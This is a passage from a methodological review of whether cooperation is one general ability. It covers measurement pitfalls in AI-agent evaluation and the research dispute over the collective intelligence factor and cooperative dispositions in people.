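If scores reflect many small skills instead of one trait, an agent's average over the old games will still predict its score on a new game that draws on the same pool of skills. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to improve cooperation, since there would be no single ability to train.

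The most obvious outside cause for language models is size, meaning the number of internal values that training adjusts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult puzzles. Scores on different sets correlated at 0.64 on average. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

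An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns proposed a different model, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. This model gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the curve apparently split the factor. Kearns instead concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. Adding size did improve the model's fit relative to its complexity. It also seemed to help predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis, where Kearns's model had an average error of 1.16, against 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but this difference was not statistically significant.

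Correcting for model size can also remove part of the trait being measured, if larger models score higher because their size gives them more of some general ability. For cooperation, it makes more sense to correct for how well agents perform alone.

Measurement error in a solo test can make two games appear to share a cooperative ability even when they share only general competence. Suppose two cooperative games correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with the solo test. With solo scores held constant, the correlation between the games is (0.60 − 0.70²)/(1 − 0.70²), or 0.22, which would suggest a small cooperative ability beyond general competence. But if the solo test has a reliability of 0.80, each game's correlation with true solo performance is 0.70/√0.80, or 0.78. With true solo performance held constant, the correlation between the games falls to about −0.03. A study that reports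 a separate cooperative factor therefore needs a very reliable measure of solo skill.

### How many games and partners

Agents' scores also vary because some games suit them and some partners do not. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to assess exams and graders, divides the variance among these sources. Suppose a study finds the following variances:

- 4 for lasting differences between agents;
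- 6 for agents doing better in some games than in others, relative to their rivals (agent-by-game);
- 4 for agents doing better with some partners than with others (agent-by-partner);
- 10 for everything else, including chance.

Some games are harder for all agents, and some partners are better for everyone. These differences do not affect the ranking of agents as long as every agent faces the same games and partners, so the calculation leaves them out.

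Agent differences make up 4 of the 24 units of variance, or 17%, in a single observation. Averaging reduces the other parts. If every agent plays five games with each of four partners, the reliability of its average is

4 / (4 + 6/5 + 4/4 + 10/20) = 0.60

This is the expected share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between agents. The same 20 observations can be much less informative in a different design.

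| 20 observations per agent | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 games, 4 partners | 0.60 |
| 10 games, 2 partners | 0.56 |
| 20 games, 1 partner | 0.45 |
| 1 game, 20 partners | 0.37 |
| 1 game, 1 partner, 20 repetitions | 0.28 |

If the residual is pure chance, as the last row assumes, repeating all 20 matches would give almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97. The study would look extremely precise, but we would still learn little from it about cooperation in general. Adding games alone would not solve this, because with four partners reliability cannot exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, however many games the agents play. Reaching 0.80 with a realistic design takes about 120 observations per agent, for example twelve games with ten partners each.

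Self-play does not fit this scheme because each agent plays with a copy of itself, so no two agents have the same partner. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a good cooperator from an agent that happens to work well with its own copy.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to benchmarks for agents that browse the web, write programs and serve customers. In the nine benchmarks of their main dataset, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of scaffold.

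Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability for models by no more than about 0.10, and on the benchmark with the lowest reliability, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the pattern matches the invented example. Cooperative games involve both scaffolds and partners, and a study that varies neither cannot separate their effects from the model's.

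### Problems specific to AI agents

Psychologists can test thousands of people, but studies of AI agents often have a few dozen subjects or fewer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix of personality measures from 25 models. With 25 independent subjects, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Discriminant validity is even harder to establish, because it depends on differences between correlations. A difference as small as 0.55 versus 0.45 would be indistinguishable from noise.

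The models are usually not independent either, because many are different sizes or versions of the same product, with similar training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a paper on how models represent different languages, warns that differences between model families could produce an entire correlation. If a study has 20 models, five from each of four families, and family accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two scores, it estimates their correlation about as precisely as a study of six unrelated models would. To account for this, Desai and colleagues randomly resampled whole families instead of single models, which gives more realistic margins of error.

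The choice of agents can also create a general factor. Suppose two tasks are unrelated among strong agents and also among weak ones, but the strong agents are two standard deviations better at both. If half the sample is strong and half is weak, the tasks will correlate at 0.5. Adding a few barely functional agents to a contest can therefore easily create the appearance of a general ability. Selection can also have the opposite effect. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, which can hide differences between models. It is also unclear which population a sample of models should represent, since new models keep replacing old ones.

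Prompt format can distort scores within a game as well as comparisons between benchmarks. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models realistic stories structured like well-known games. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories made 14 models more self-interested on average. The share of choices that fitted an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own move, rose by 7.7 percentage points, while the share that was best for both players together fell by 10.6 points. When models saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, they chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. A battery that includes payoffs in every prompt may therefore measure how models respond to payoff tables, which would make scores on its games correlate.

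Finally, a language model's training data may have included the test, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues mention that models did markedly worse on new questions written to resemble those in a popular mathematics benchmark, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. Contamination is almost unavoidable with famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because training data contains many discussions of them and their recommended strategies. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tried to prevent recognition by leaving out the game's name and the story about prisoners, but a model might still recognise the game from its payoffs, which came from an earlier study. Contamination can make scores correlate as well as raising them, because a model that recalls game theory textbooks well will do better in all the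 textbook games, even if it plays very badly in a game nobody has written about. Inventing new games therefore protects against contamination better than renaming old ones.

### Transfer and correlation

Two different tests can show whether skill in one game goes with skill in another. Researchers can compare many agents to see whether those that are good at game A are also good at game B (correlation across agents), or train a single agent on A to see whether it improves at B (transfer within an agent).

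Scores on two tasks can be correlated even when practising one does not improve the other. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, but learning rare words will not improve their arithmetic. Similarly, language models with better general training may do better at both Hanabi and bargaining, even if practising only Hanabi does not make a model better at bargaining.

Transfer does not imply correlation either. Suppose four agents score 10, 20, 30 and 40 in game A and 30, 10, 40 and 20 in game B. The correlation is zero. Each agent then trains on A and gains 20 points in A and 10 in B. The transfer is large, but the correlation remains zero because the agents' differences in B are unrelated to their differences in A.

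Transfer is easier to study in AI agents than in people because researchers can copy an agent and train only one of the copies. Any difference between the two then comes from the training or from chance. But researchers still have to find out what the training improved. Cronbach and Meehl cite the argument that an intelligence test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching for it also improves pupils' schoolwork, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. An agent that practises one cooperative game may learn to read the screen faster or to write its moves in the correct form, and both would help it in the next game. A transfer experiment therefore needs solo tasks in the same format. If the agent improves just as much at those, its progress in the second game is no evidence that it has learned to cooperate.

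## The collective intelligence factor in human groups

The best-known search for a general factor in teamwork involved human groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) started from the g factor, the general factor in individuals' mental test scores. People who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, and they asked whether groups show the same pattern. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, and called the factor behind it c. Researchers have argued about c ever since, mostly over how much a single factor can explain and how much of c comes from the individual members.

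### The 2010 experiments

In Study 1, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles (matrix reasoning), made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Woolley and colleagues chose these tasks to cover all four parts of a standard classification of group work: generating ideas, choosing, negotiating and executing. Each person also took an intelligence test alone. At the end, every group played checkers against a computer, and its performance was the outcome that c should predict.

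All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50 with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In individual intelligence tests the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%, so the groups resembled individuals in this respect. A group's c score, which combines its results on the five tasks, had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers. The correlation with the checkers result was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of the group's members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member, and neither was statistically significant.

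With only forty groups, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.72. Typing alone correlated with checkers at 0.44 in Woolley and colleagues' table, so adding the other four tasks improved the prediction only moderately.

Study 2 had 579 people in 152 groups of two to five. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. Some groups did five extra tasks, and the results still fitted a single factor. This time the criterion was a design task, in which groups built a model house with a garage and a pool from limited materials under strict building rules. When Woolley and colleagues used c and average intelligence together to predict performance on this task, the standardized coefficients were 0.36 for c and 0.05 for average intelligence.

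They also gave the design task to 63 people working alone. Intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33 among these people, while average intelligence correlated with performance at only 0.18 among the groups. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance in samples this small, so it is weak evidence that intelligence matters less once people work together.

Woolley and colleagues then looked for what might produce a high c. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it, but several other things did:

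| Attribute of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Uneven turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |

The study measured social sensitivity with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Women scored higher on this test than men, which largely explained the correlation between c and the proportion of women in a group. The study measured turn-taking in some of the groups with electronic badges that recorded who spoke. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores.

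These correlations are weak evidence that a team's social skill matters more than its intelligence, though they are the source of that popular claim. With at most 192 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of at least ±0.13, so 0.26 for social skill and 0.15 for intelligence are hard to tell apart.

### Weak loadings, low effort and nested data

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that support for c was generally weak. Their main objection was that the factor explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. The loadings from the 2010 experiments, listed in a later review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), show this clearly. The square of a task's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains.

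| Task | Study 1, five tasks | Study 2, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 53% | 37% |
| Typing | 48% | 23% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 32% | 5% |
| Moral reasoning | 13% | 1% |
| Brainstorming | 10% | 34% |
| Average over all tasks in the study | 31% | 22% |

The averages are well below the headline figures of 43% and 44% because those figures include variance specific to single tasks. In Study 2, a group's c was almost unrelated to its moral reasoning and only weakly related to how well it planned a shopping trip. The factor mainly reflects performance on puzzles, typing and, in Study 2, word tasks and brainstorming.

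None of the eight samples that Rowe and colleagues examined reached the average of at least 50% that some statisticians recommend before treating a factor as well measured. But a short intelligence test that 85 people took individually reached only 30%, although it fitted a single factor very well. Rejecting c for this reason alone would therefore mean rejecting many measures of g too.

Credé and Howardson also proposed two ways in which the correlations could arise without any collective intelligence. One is that a few groups make little effort. Suppose scores on different tasks were uncorrelated among groups that tried, but 2 groups out of 40 made little effort and scored three standard deviations lower on every task. Across all 40 groups, the tasks would then correlate at about 0.30, slightly more than the average in Study 1.

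The published figures from Study 1 are consistent with this. The lowest c score was 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, while the highest was only 1.56 above it. In both matrix reasoning and the shopping task, the worst result was about three standard deviations below the mean. These figures don't show whether the same groups came last each time, or whether the lowest-scoring groups were lazy, confused or bad at the tasks.

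The other explanation is that group members bring the same individual skills to every task. If a group's score is the sum of what its members would have scored alone, and individuals' scores on two tasks correlate at 0.28, then the scores of randomly formed groups will also correlate at 0.28, even without any cooperation. Credé and Howardson ran simulations of this kind. According to Rowe and colleagues, removing individuals' contributions eliminated most of what the tasks had in common at the group level.

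Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data support neither explanation and that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the loadings. They agreed that researchers need better measures of collective intelligence. Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, summarise two of the reply's points: that Credé and Howardson had misunderstood the scoring, and that their simulation made assumptions that do not hold for most of the tasks the groups performed.

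The original data give this reply some support, at least for intelligence. If groups merely added up their members' intelligence, an individual intelligence test should behave like one more task in the battery, and average intelligence would correlate with the sum of the five task scores at about 0.43. Its correlation with c across both studies was 0.15, with a margin of error that excludes 0.43. But people also bring other skills to a group, such as typing speed or fluency in English, and controlling for intelligence does not remove their effects. This is a serious gap, because typing had the second-highest loading in Study 1.

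### Groups that communicate by text

If c is a general property of a group, it should still appear when the members communicate in a different way. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, tested this with 324 people in 86 groups of three to five, who could communicate only by text chat. The groups brainstormed, chose among alternatives, negotiated a shared task and completed a more complex task that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no selection of three or more tasks produced a single factor.

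To check that the tasks were sound tests, Barlow and Dennis first gave them to 91 people working alone, as they explain in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). The individuals' scores formed a single factor, which correlated at 0.32 with an established intelligence test. No such factor appeared when groups did the tasks by chat. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the factor found in 2010 was an ability to work well face to face.

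This conclusion conflicts with an experiment by some of the original researchers. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) compared 32 groups that met in person with 36 that used text chat. Rowe and colleagues list a first factor that explained 49% of the variance for the groups that met and 41% for those that chatted. The eyes test predicted c equally well in both, even though people in a text chat cannot see each other. The test presumably measures a broader ability to work out what others think.

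Text chat alone therefore does not make the factor disappear, and the choice of tasks more likely explains the difference. Rowe and colleagues criticise Barlow and Dennis's tasks because there is little evidence that they are reliable tests of mental ability. The complex task was supposed to combine the other three, but its correlations with them were only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. This criticism doesn't explain why the same tasks formed a factor among individuals.

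A follow-up by Barlow and Dennis offers a possible explanation. They had 129 online groups do three tasks, and gave 65 of the groups preparation for each task that reduced the need to coordinate. In the 64 control groups, only one of the three correlations between tasks was positive. In the prepared groups, all three were positive, and the first factor accounted for 46% of the variance. Three unrelated tasks would give 33%, so 46% implies an average correlation of only about 0.19. The factor was weak, but it correlated at 0.34 with members' average intelligence.

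Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, interpret such results by distinguishing production from coordination. Production is work that members do individually, and coordination is managing how their contributions depend on each other. Copying a text is almost pure production, because the group's output is the sum of what each member types. Reaching a joint moral judgement is mostly coordination. As far as Gimpel and colleagues know, production tasks with clear solutions made up a major share of the test battery in every study that found a c factor.

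The collective intelligence factor, c, is easiest to find where group members least need to cooperate, which is a problem for interpreting it as a measure of cooperation.

### The intelligence of the members

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, accepted that groups have a general factor but argued that it is simply the members' intelligence. Their three studies tested 26, 40 and 40 groups. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and the first factor accounted for about 40% to 50% of the variance in the studies for which Rowe and colleagues list a figure. Bates and Gupta estimated that members' intelligence explained around 80% of the differences between groups. The corresponding correlation in the 2010 experiments was 0.15, which implies about 2%.

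Part of this gap probably comes from the tests. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tasks like those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as matrix puzzles and finding missing letters, and performance on such tasks depends heavily on g. The 2010 battery also included typing, moral judgement and shopping. The 80% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 106 groups in total. Still, the disagreement between the studies is basic, because if Bates and Gupta are right, testing a group adds little to testing its members.

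Other results lie between these extremes. Rowe and colleagues found five samples with a reported correlation between members' average intelligence and c. The mean correlation was 0.19 overall, 0.10 in the three samples from Woolley and various co-authors, and 0.32 in the two from independent researchers. Five samples are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the laboratories or from chance, but the difference makes it harder to argue that c is purely collective.

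The c studies also conflict with older research on how members' intelligence affects teams. Rowe and colleagues combined three earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance. Their own meta-analysis of the c studies found a correlation of 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.20. It covered only 366 groups, because most c studies did not control for members' intelligence when predicting performance.

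The 0.06 is less surprising given the six correlations behind it. Four were 0.18, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20. The other two, −0.02 and −0.21, came from the same 59 teams of business students, where the criterion was how quickly their exam results improved. One of the two measures of improvement subtracted individual members' gains, so there was little reason to expect it to reflect individual intelligence. Without these two correlations, the simple average is about 0.16.

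Random assignment probably lowers the correlation further. If individuals' IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or about 8.7 points. Real organisations may group able people together, which would make average intelligence vary more between teams and its effect easier to detect. So the c experiments do not show that intelligence is unimportant in teamwork.

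Members can also raise a group's score without interacting. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosinski and co-workers, who had people solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles, individually online. They then formed imaginary groups and took the most common answer in each as the group's answer. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122 on this test, while imaginary groups of 12 reached the equivalent of 145. These groups would therefore have scored as highly intelligent on a battery of such puzzles.

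Measuring cooperative ability, in the sense of achieving joint gains, requires comparing a group with what its members could do separately. Research on synergy does this. Janssens and colleagues explain that a group shows weak synergy if it outperforms its average member and strong synergy if it outperforms its best one. On some problems with correct answers, groups of three were large enough to beat the best of three individuals. But brainstorming groups at Yale produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. A group could therefore score well on brainstorming, and get a higher c, even though its members would have produced more ideas working alone.

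### Pooled data and outside criteria

Woolley and her co-authors answered their critics with a much larger dataset. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of how the group collaborated were about twice as important for predicting c as the skill of individual members. The collaboration measures included how well members' contributions matched their skills and how well the group coordinated its work.

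The number of groups makes it unlikely that the original correlations were a fluke, but it is weaker evidence that c is general. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same team and used the same online battery, and that only about half had been published. Riedl and colleagues left out the studies by Barlow and Dennis and by Bates and Gupta. Their results therefore show that this battery reliably produces one dominant factor, but not whether a different choice of tasks would.

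The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues included the independent studies. It covered 19 samples with 1,359 groups, coincidentally almost the same total as in Riedl and colleagues. About 350 of these groups came from researchers outside the original team. The rest may overlap heavily with the groups that Riedl and colleagues analysed, so adding the two totals could greatly exaggerate the evidence.

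In the 12 samples with usable correlations, 163 of the 171 correlations between tasks were positive. Most of the negative ones came from Barlow and Dennis's research. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance on average. Yet Rowe and colleagues noticed that every attempt by the original team and its associates to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Bates and Gupta's study counts as a partial failure here because they found a general factor but attributed it to members' intelligence.

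The practical value of c depends mostly on whether it predicts anything outside the battery. Rowe and colleagues found nine correlations between c and outside criteria, in eight samples.

| Criterion | Groups | Correlation with c |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in earnings in a coordination game | 98 | 0.58 |
| Checkers against a computer | 40 | 0.52 |
| Improvement in business students' exams | 59 | 0.29 |
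| Improvement in the same exams beyond individual gains | 59 | 0.29 |
| Architectural design | 152 | 0.28 |
| Student project, rated by other students | 116 | 0.25 |
| Student presentation, after a long delay | 115 | 0.11 |
| Ranking equipment for survival on the moon | 29 | 0.10 |
| Change in learning behaviour of video-game teams | 248 | −0.15 |

The pooled correlation was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Janssens and colleagues give the student project sample as 25 groups instead of 116, so the total of 857 groups may be slightly too high. A correlation of 0.26 means that c accounts for about 7% of the variance in the criteria (0.26 squared). The correlation is useful but modest, and no higher than the 0.28 that older studies found for members' average intelligence.

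The results behind the average also differ widely. About 86% of the variation between the nine results is beyond what chance would produce, so there is probably no single correlation between c and performance. Some of the spread depends on which outcome one selects. The −0.15 for the video-game teams, who played *League of Legends*, refers to how their handling of errors changed over six months, but Janssens and colleagues report that c in the same study did predict the teams' later performance in the game.

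The coordination game is the most relevant criterion for cooperation and also has the highest correlation with c. In this minimum-effort game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. All players do best if all make the maximum effort, but anyone who tries harder than the member who tries least wastes the extra effort. The game is like a stag hunt with several players. The groups could not discuss their choices, and those with a higher c increased their earnings faster over ten rounds.

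This is encouraging evidence that c captures something about coordination beyond pooling answers. But it comes from a single study by the original team, and the correlation of 0.58 is approximate. Rowe and colleagues calculated it from the share of variance that a statistical model explained. If the model's other variables, such as team size, contributed to that share, the true correlation with c is lower.

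Most of the individual studies were also too small. A study needs about 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and only 6 of the 19 samples had that many. Roughly four in five studies would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the pooled 0.26. Small samples can explain some of the failed replications, but they also make the striking positive results less trustworthy.

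### One factor or several

Researchers who agree that group scores correlate still disagree about the number of factors. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled 128 correlations from 13 studies and sorted the tasks into five types. The pooled correlations between types ranged from −0.17 to 0.17 and averaged about zero. A one-factor model fit poorly, and they preferred three factors, which they called idea generation, conflict resolution and execution.

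Each of these factors loaded highly on only one type of task. The analysis therefore shows little more than that the types were unrelated, and does not identify three broader abilities.

The near-zero average is also hard to reconcile with the studies behind it. Rowe and colleagues drew on mostly the same samples, and the correlations they counted average about 0.25. A statistical adjustment probably explains the difference. Graf and colleagues used a model to predict the correlations for a particular collaboration setting, such as online or face to face, rather than simply averaging the published ones, and they assumed that the setting shifts all correlations equally. They also seem to have counted 68 groups twice, because one paper's 32 face-to-face groups and 36 online groups reappear as a sample of 68 in another. They described their results as preliminary.

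In a later and larger comparison, Graf-Drasch and co-authors (2022) reached a more moderate conclusion. They distinguished well-structured tasks, which have verifiably correct answers, from ill-structured ones, which do not. A single factor fitted well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. Ill-structured tasks required several factors, depending on whether the groups had to make decisions, plan, be creative, or deal with conflict and mixed motives. Gimpel and colleagues therefore conclude that we cannot infer a group's performance on one ill-structured task from its performance on another.

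If this is correct, c is least general in the situations that mixed-motive games are meant to represent. A group that is good at some puzzles will probably be good at others, but it may be bad at dividing scarce resources. The shopping trip, the task most like a negotiation in the 2010 battery, had one of the lowest loadings in Study 2.

Most well-structured tasks need little coordination and many ill-structured ones need a lot, so it is difficult to tell whether structure or coordination matters. Gimpel and colleagues studied well-structured tasks that do need coordination, such as agreeing on a numerical estimate. They ran an experiment with 64 online groups, using a chatbot that gave advice on how to organise the work. With this help, members' average intelligence was related to group performance on such tasks. This suggests that poor coordination can hide the effect of individual ability,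 though it does not show that the groups acquired a general skill.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro had 85 students in 29 groups complete two vocabulary tests, matrix puzzles, a brainstorming task and a test of memory and attention based on a short film. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted them as crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems). Both individual and collective measures correlated at 0.40 to 0.47 with the students' marks for group assignments.

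The study's 29 groups are far too few to choose between factor models with confidence. Two of the five tests in its battery measured vocabulary, which also made a knowledge factor likely. The study does not add to the evidence in the 2021 review, which had already included the same groups from an unpublished doctoral thesis.

The original team has also moved away from a single-factor model. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, which correspond to collective memory, attention and reasoning. Hierarchical models of individual intelligence have a similar form.

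Kommol and colleagues analysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Riedl and colleagues reported the same three numbers in 2021, and Riedl and Woolley worked on both papers, so the two analyses almost certainly use the same data. The newer analysis therefore describes the 2021 correlations differently rather than replicating them. It also has the same main limitation, that all the groups completed the same battery.

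How general c is depends on which tasks belong in the battery, so more data from one battery will not settle the question. Rowe and colleagues note that researchers have mostly chosen tasks from the four-part classification that Woolley and colleagues used, and that its categories lack an empirical basis. *The Task Space* instead describes 102 tasks from research on teams along many dimensions, so that researchers can calculate how similar any two tasks are. They could then check whether correlations between group scores fall as tasks become less alike. If correlations stayed well above zero even between very different tasks, c would be general in a way nobody has yet demonstrated.

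### What carries over to AI agents

Even if all of Woolley and colleagues' claims about c are true, they don't show that individuals have a general cooperative ability. Woolley and colleagues define c as a property of the group, and they measured it in groups whose members stayed the same throughout. Their findings show that some teams do better than others on many tasks, but not that a member of a good team would do well in a different one.

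These two things can be very different. In a made-up example, four people, A, B, C and D, play many games in pairs, and every pair gets the same score in every game.

| Pair | Score in each game |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| C and D | 10 |
| A and D | 7 |
| B and C | 7 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and D | 4 |

A factor analysis of the pairs would find a perfect c factor, because the same pairs win every time. Yet each person averages 7 points over the three possible partners, so nobody is a better cooperator than anybody else. The differences come entirely from how well particular people suit each other. If each person belongs to only one team, researchers cannot distinguish this case from one in which some people are good partners for everyone. To do so, they have to move people between teams, as some have done.

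The correlates of c are weak evidence that individuals matter. People presumably keep their social sensitivity when they change teams, so if it raises c, a socially sensitive person should help most groups. But the correlation of 0.26 is between c and a group's average sensitivity, and it explains about 7% of the variance in c. Turn-taking was more strongly correlated with c, and it depends on everyone in the conversation, since the same person may talk too much in a quiet group and hardly at all in a loud one.

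For AI agents, the counterpart of c would be a common factor in self-play scores on many games. Like any self-play score, this factor would not show that the models work well with other partners. Some researchers have begun to look for a c factor in groups of AI agents, and the same caution applies to their results.

The dispute over members' intelligence also arises with AI agents. A strong language model may raise a team's score because each copy is good at the task, just as fast typists raise a group's typing score. This is much easier to check with AI agents than with people. Researchers can compare a team of copies with a single copy given the same task and the same total computation. They can also put one agent into hundreds of teams without it remembering any of the others, which psychologists can't do with a person.

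## Do individual people cooperate consistently?

The c factor describes groups, so it does not show whether a person who cooperates in one setting also cooperates in others. Most research on individuals studies their disposition to cooperate, which economists usually measure by letting people share money with strangers. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another player, who has no say. In a trust game, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Researchers usually interpret giving in the dictator game as altruism, sending money in the trust game as trust, and returning it as trustworthiness.

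### The cooperative phenotype

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people play one round each of a dictator game, both roles of a trust game and a public goods game. They also played a series of punishment games. Choices in the cooperation games loaded on one factor, and choices in the punishment games on another. The researchers called the tendency behind the first factor a "cooperative phenotype", meaning a general and stable inclination to give something up to benefit others. They added that expectations about other players and a concern for fairness also affect choices in some of the games.

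The correlations between games replicate well. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) found them in data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Behaviour was about equally stable over time in the Norwegian and American samples. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested the same people in ten situations, which included coordination, division of labour, generosity and trust. Individuals tended to behave consistently, and different aspects of cooperation were correlated.

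However, these games share features unrelated to cooperation in general. Players typically receive money they did not earn and have anonymous partners they do not expect to meet again. The common factor might therefore reflect only how people react to this unusual situation. In the 2014 data, average giving predicted how strongly people endorsed cooperative values, but not how often they said they had cooperated in the past.

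In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) tested whether people cooperate consistently, using 276 participants, mostly students. Each played six rounds as dictator, six as sender and six as returner. They then filled in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and 587 friends, relatives and other acquaintances answered the same questions about them.

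A single-factor model fitted the choices badly. Three factors, one for each kind of decision, fitted well and correlated at 0.53 to 0.63. McAuliffe and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model, with a general factor and factors specific to certain games. This model fits about as well as the three correlated factors do, so its good fit is no evidence that a general factor exists. They had to choose one kind of decision to define the general factor and chose returning money in the trust game, so the factor is closer to trustworthiness than to a neutral average of all three kinds.

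The factor matters only if it predicts something outside the games. The table shows its correlations with the questionnaires, using choices from the first session and from a second session that 200 people returned for at least a week later.

| Trait | Own report, session 1 | Peers' report, session 1 | Own report, session 2 | Peers' report, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
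| Trust | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

In the first session, every correlation except the one of 0.14 was statistically significant. McAuliffe and colleagues concluded that the games have more in common than their setting. In the second session, only the correlation with peer-reported trustworthiness remained significant. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with economic games changes which traits the games measure.

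This explanation fits the results for trust, where the correlations almost disappeared. It fits altruism less well, because the correlation with peers' reports barely changed (0.17 and 0.15), and the main change was that it lost statistical significance. The first session is decent evidence of a broad disposition, since peers had no reason to answer in a way that matched the games. But the disposition is weak, or at least the games measure it poorly, because a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variance and one of 0.33 for only 11%.

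### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Questionnaires only measure what people report doing. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared games with what people actually did. Participants reported their past helpful acts on the first day and played seven games on the second. On the third day they did an unrelated task and, on the way out, encountered a situation the researchers had staged. These situations included requests to help carry boxes or give money to charity, according to LSE's *Learning about pro-social behaviours out of the lab*. Only one of 40 correlations between games and field behaviour was statistically significant, and none was after correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, about two of 40 tests would be significant by chance alone.

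Each participant met only one of the five staged situations, and only half faced certain decisions in the games. Every correlation therefore rests on a fraction of the sample, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects. Earlier studies suggest that the effect is small. In a meta-analysis of them, the average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant.

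A low average correlation like this does not rule out a broad trait, because a single act is a very noisy measure of a person. If any two cooperative acts in different situations correlate at 0.14, the average of ten acts would correlate with the average of ten others at (10 × 0.14)/(1 + 9 × 0.14), or 0.62. The acts have to come from different situations, because averaging ten rounds of the dictator game would mostly give a better measure of how someone plays that game.

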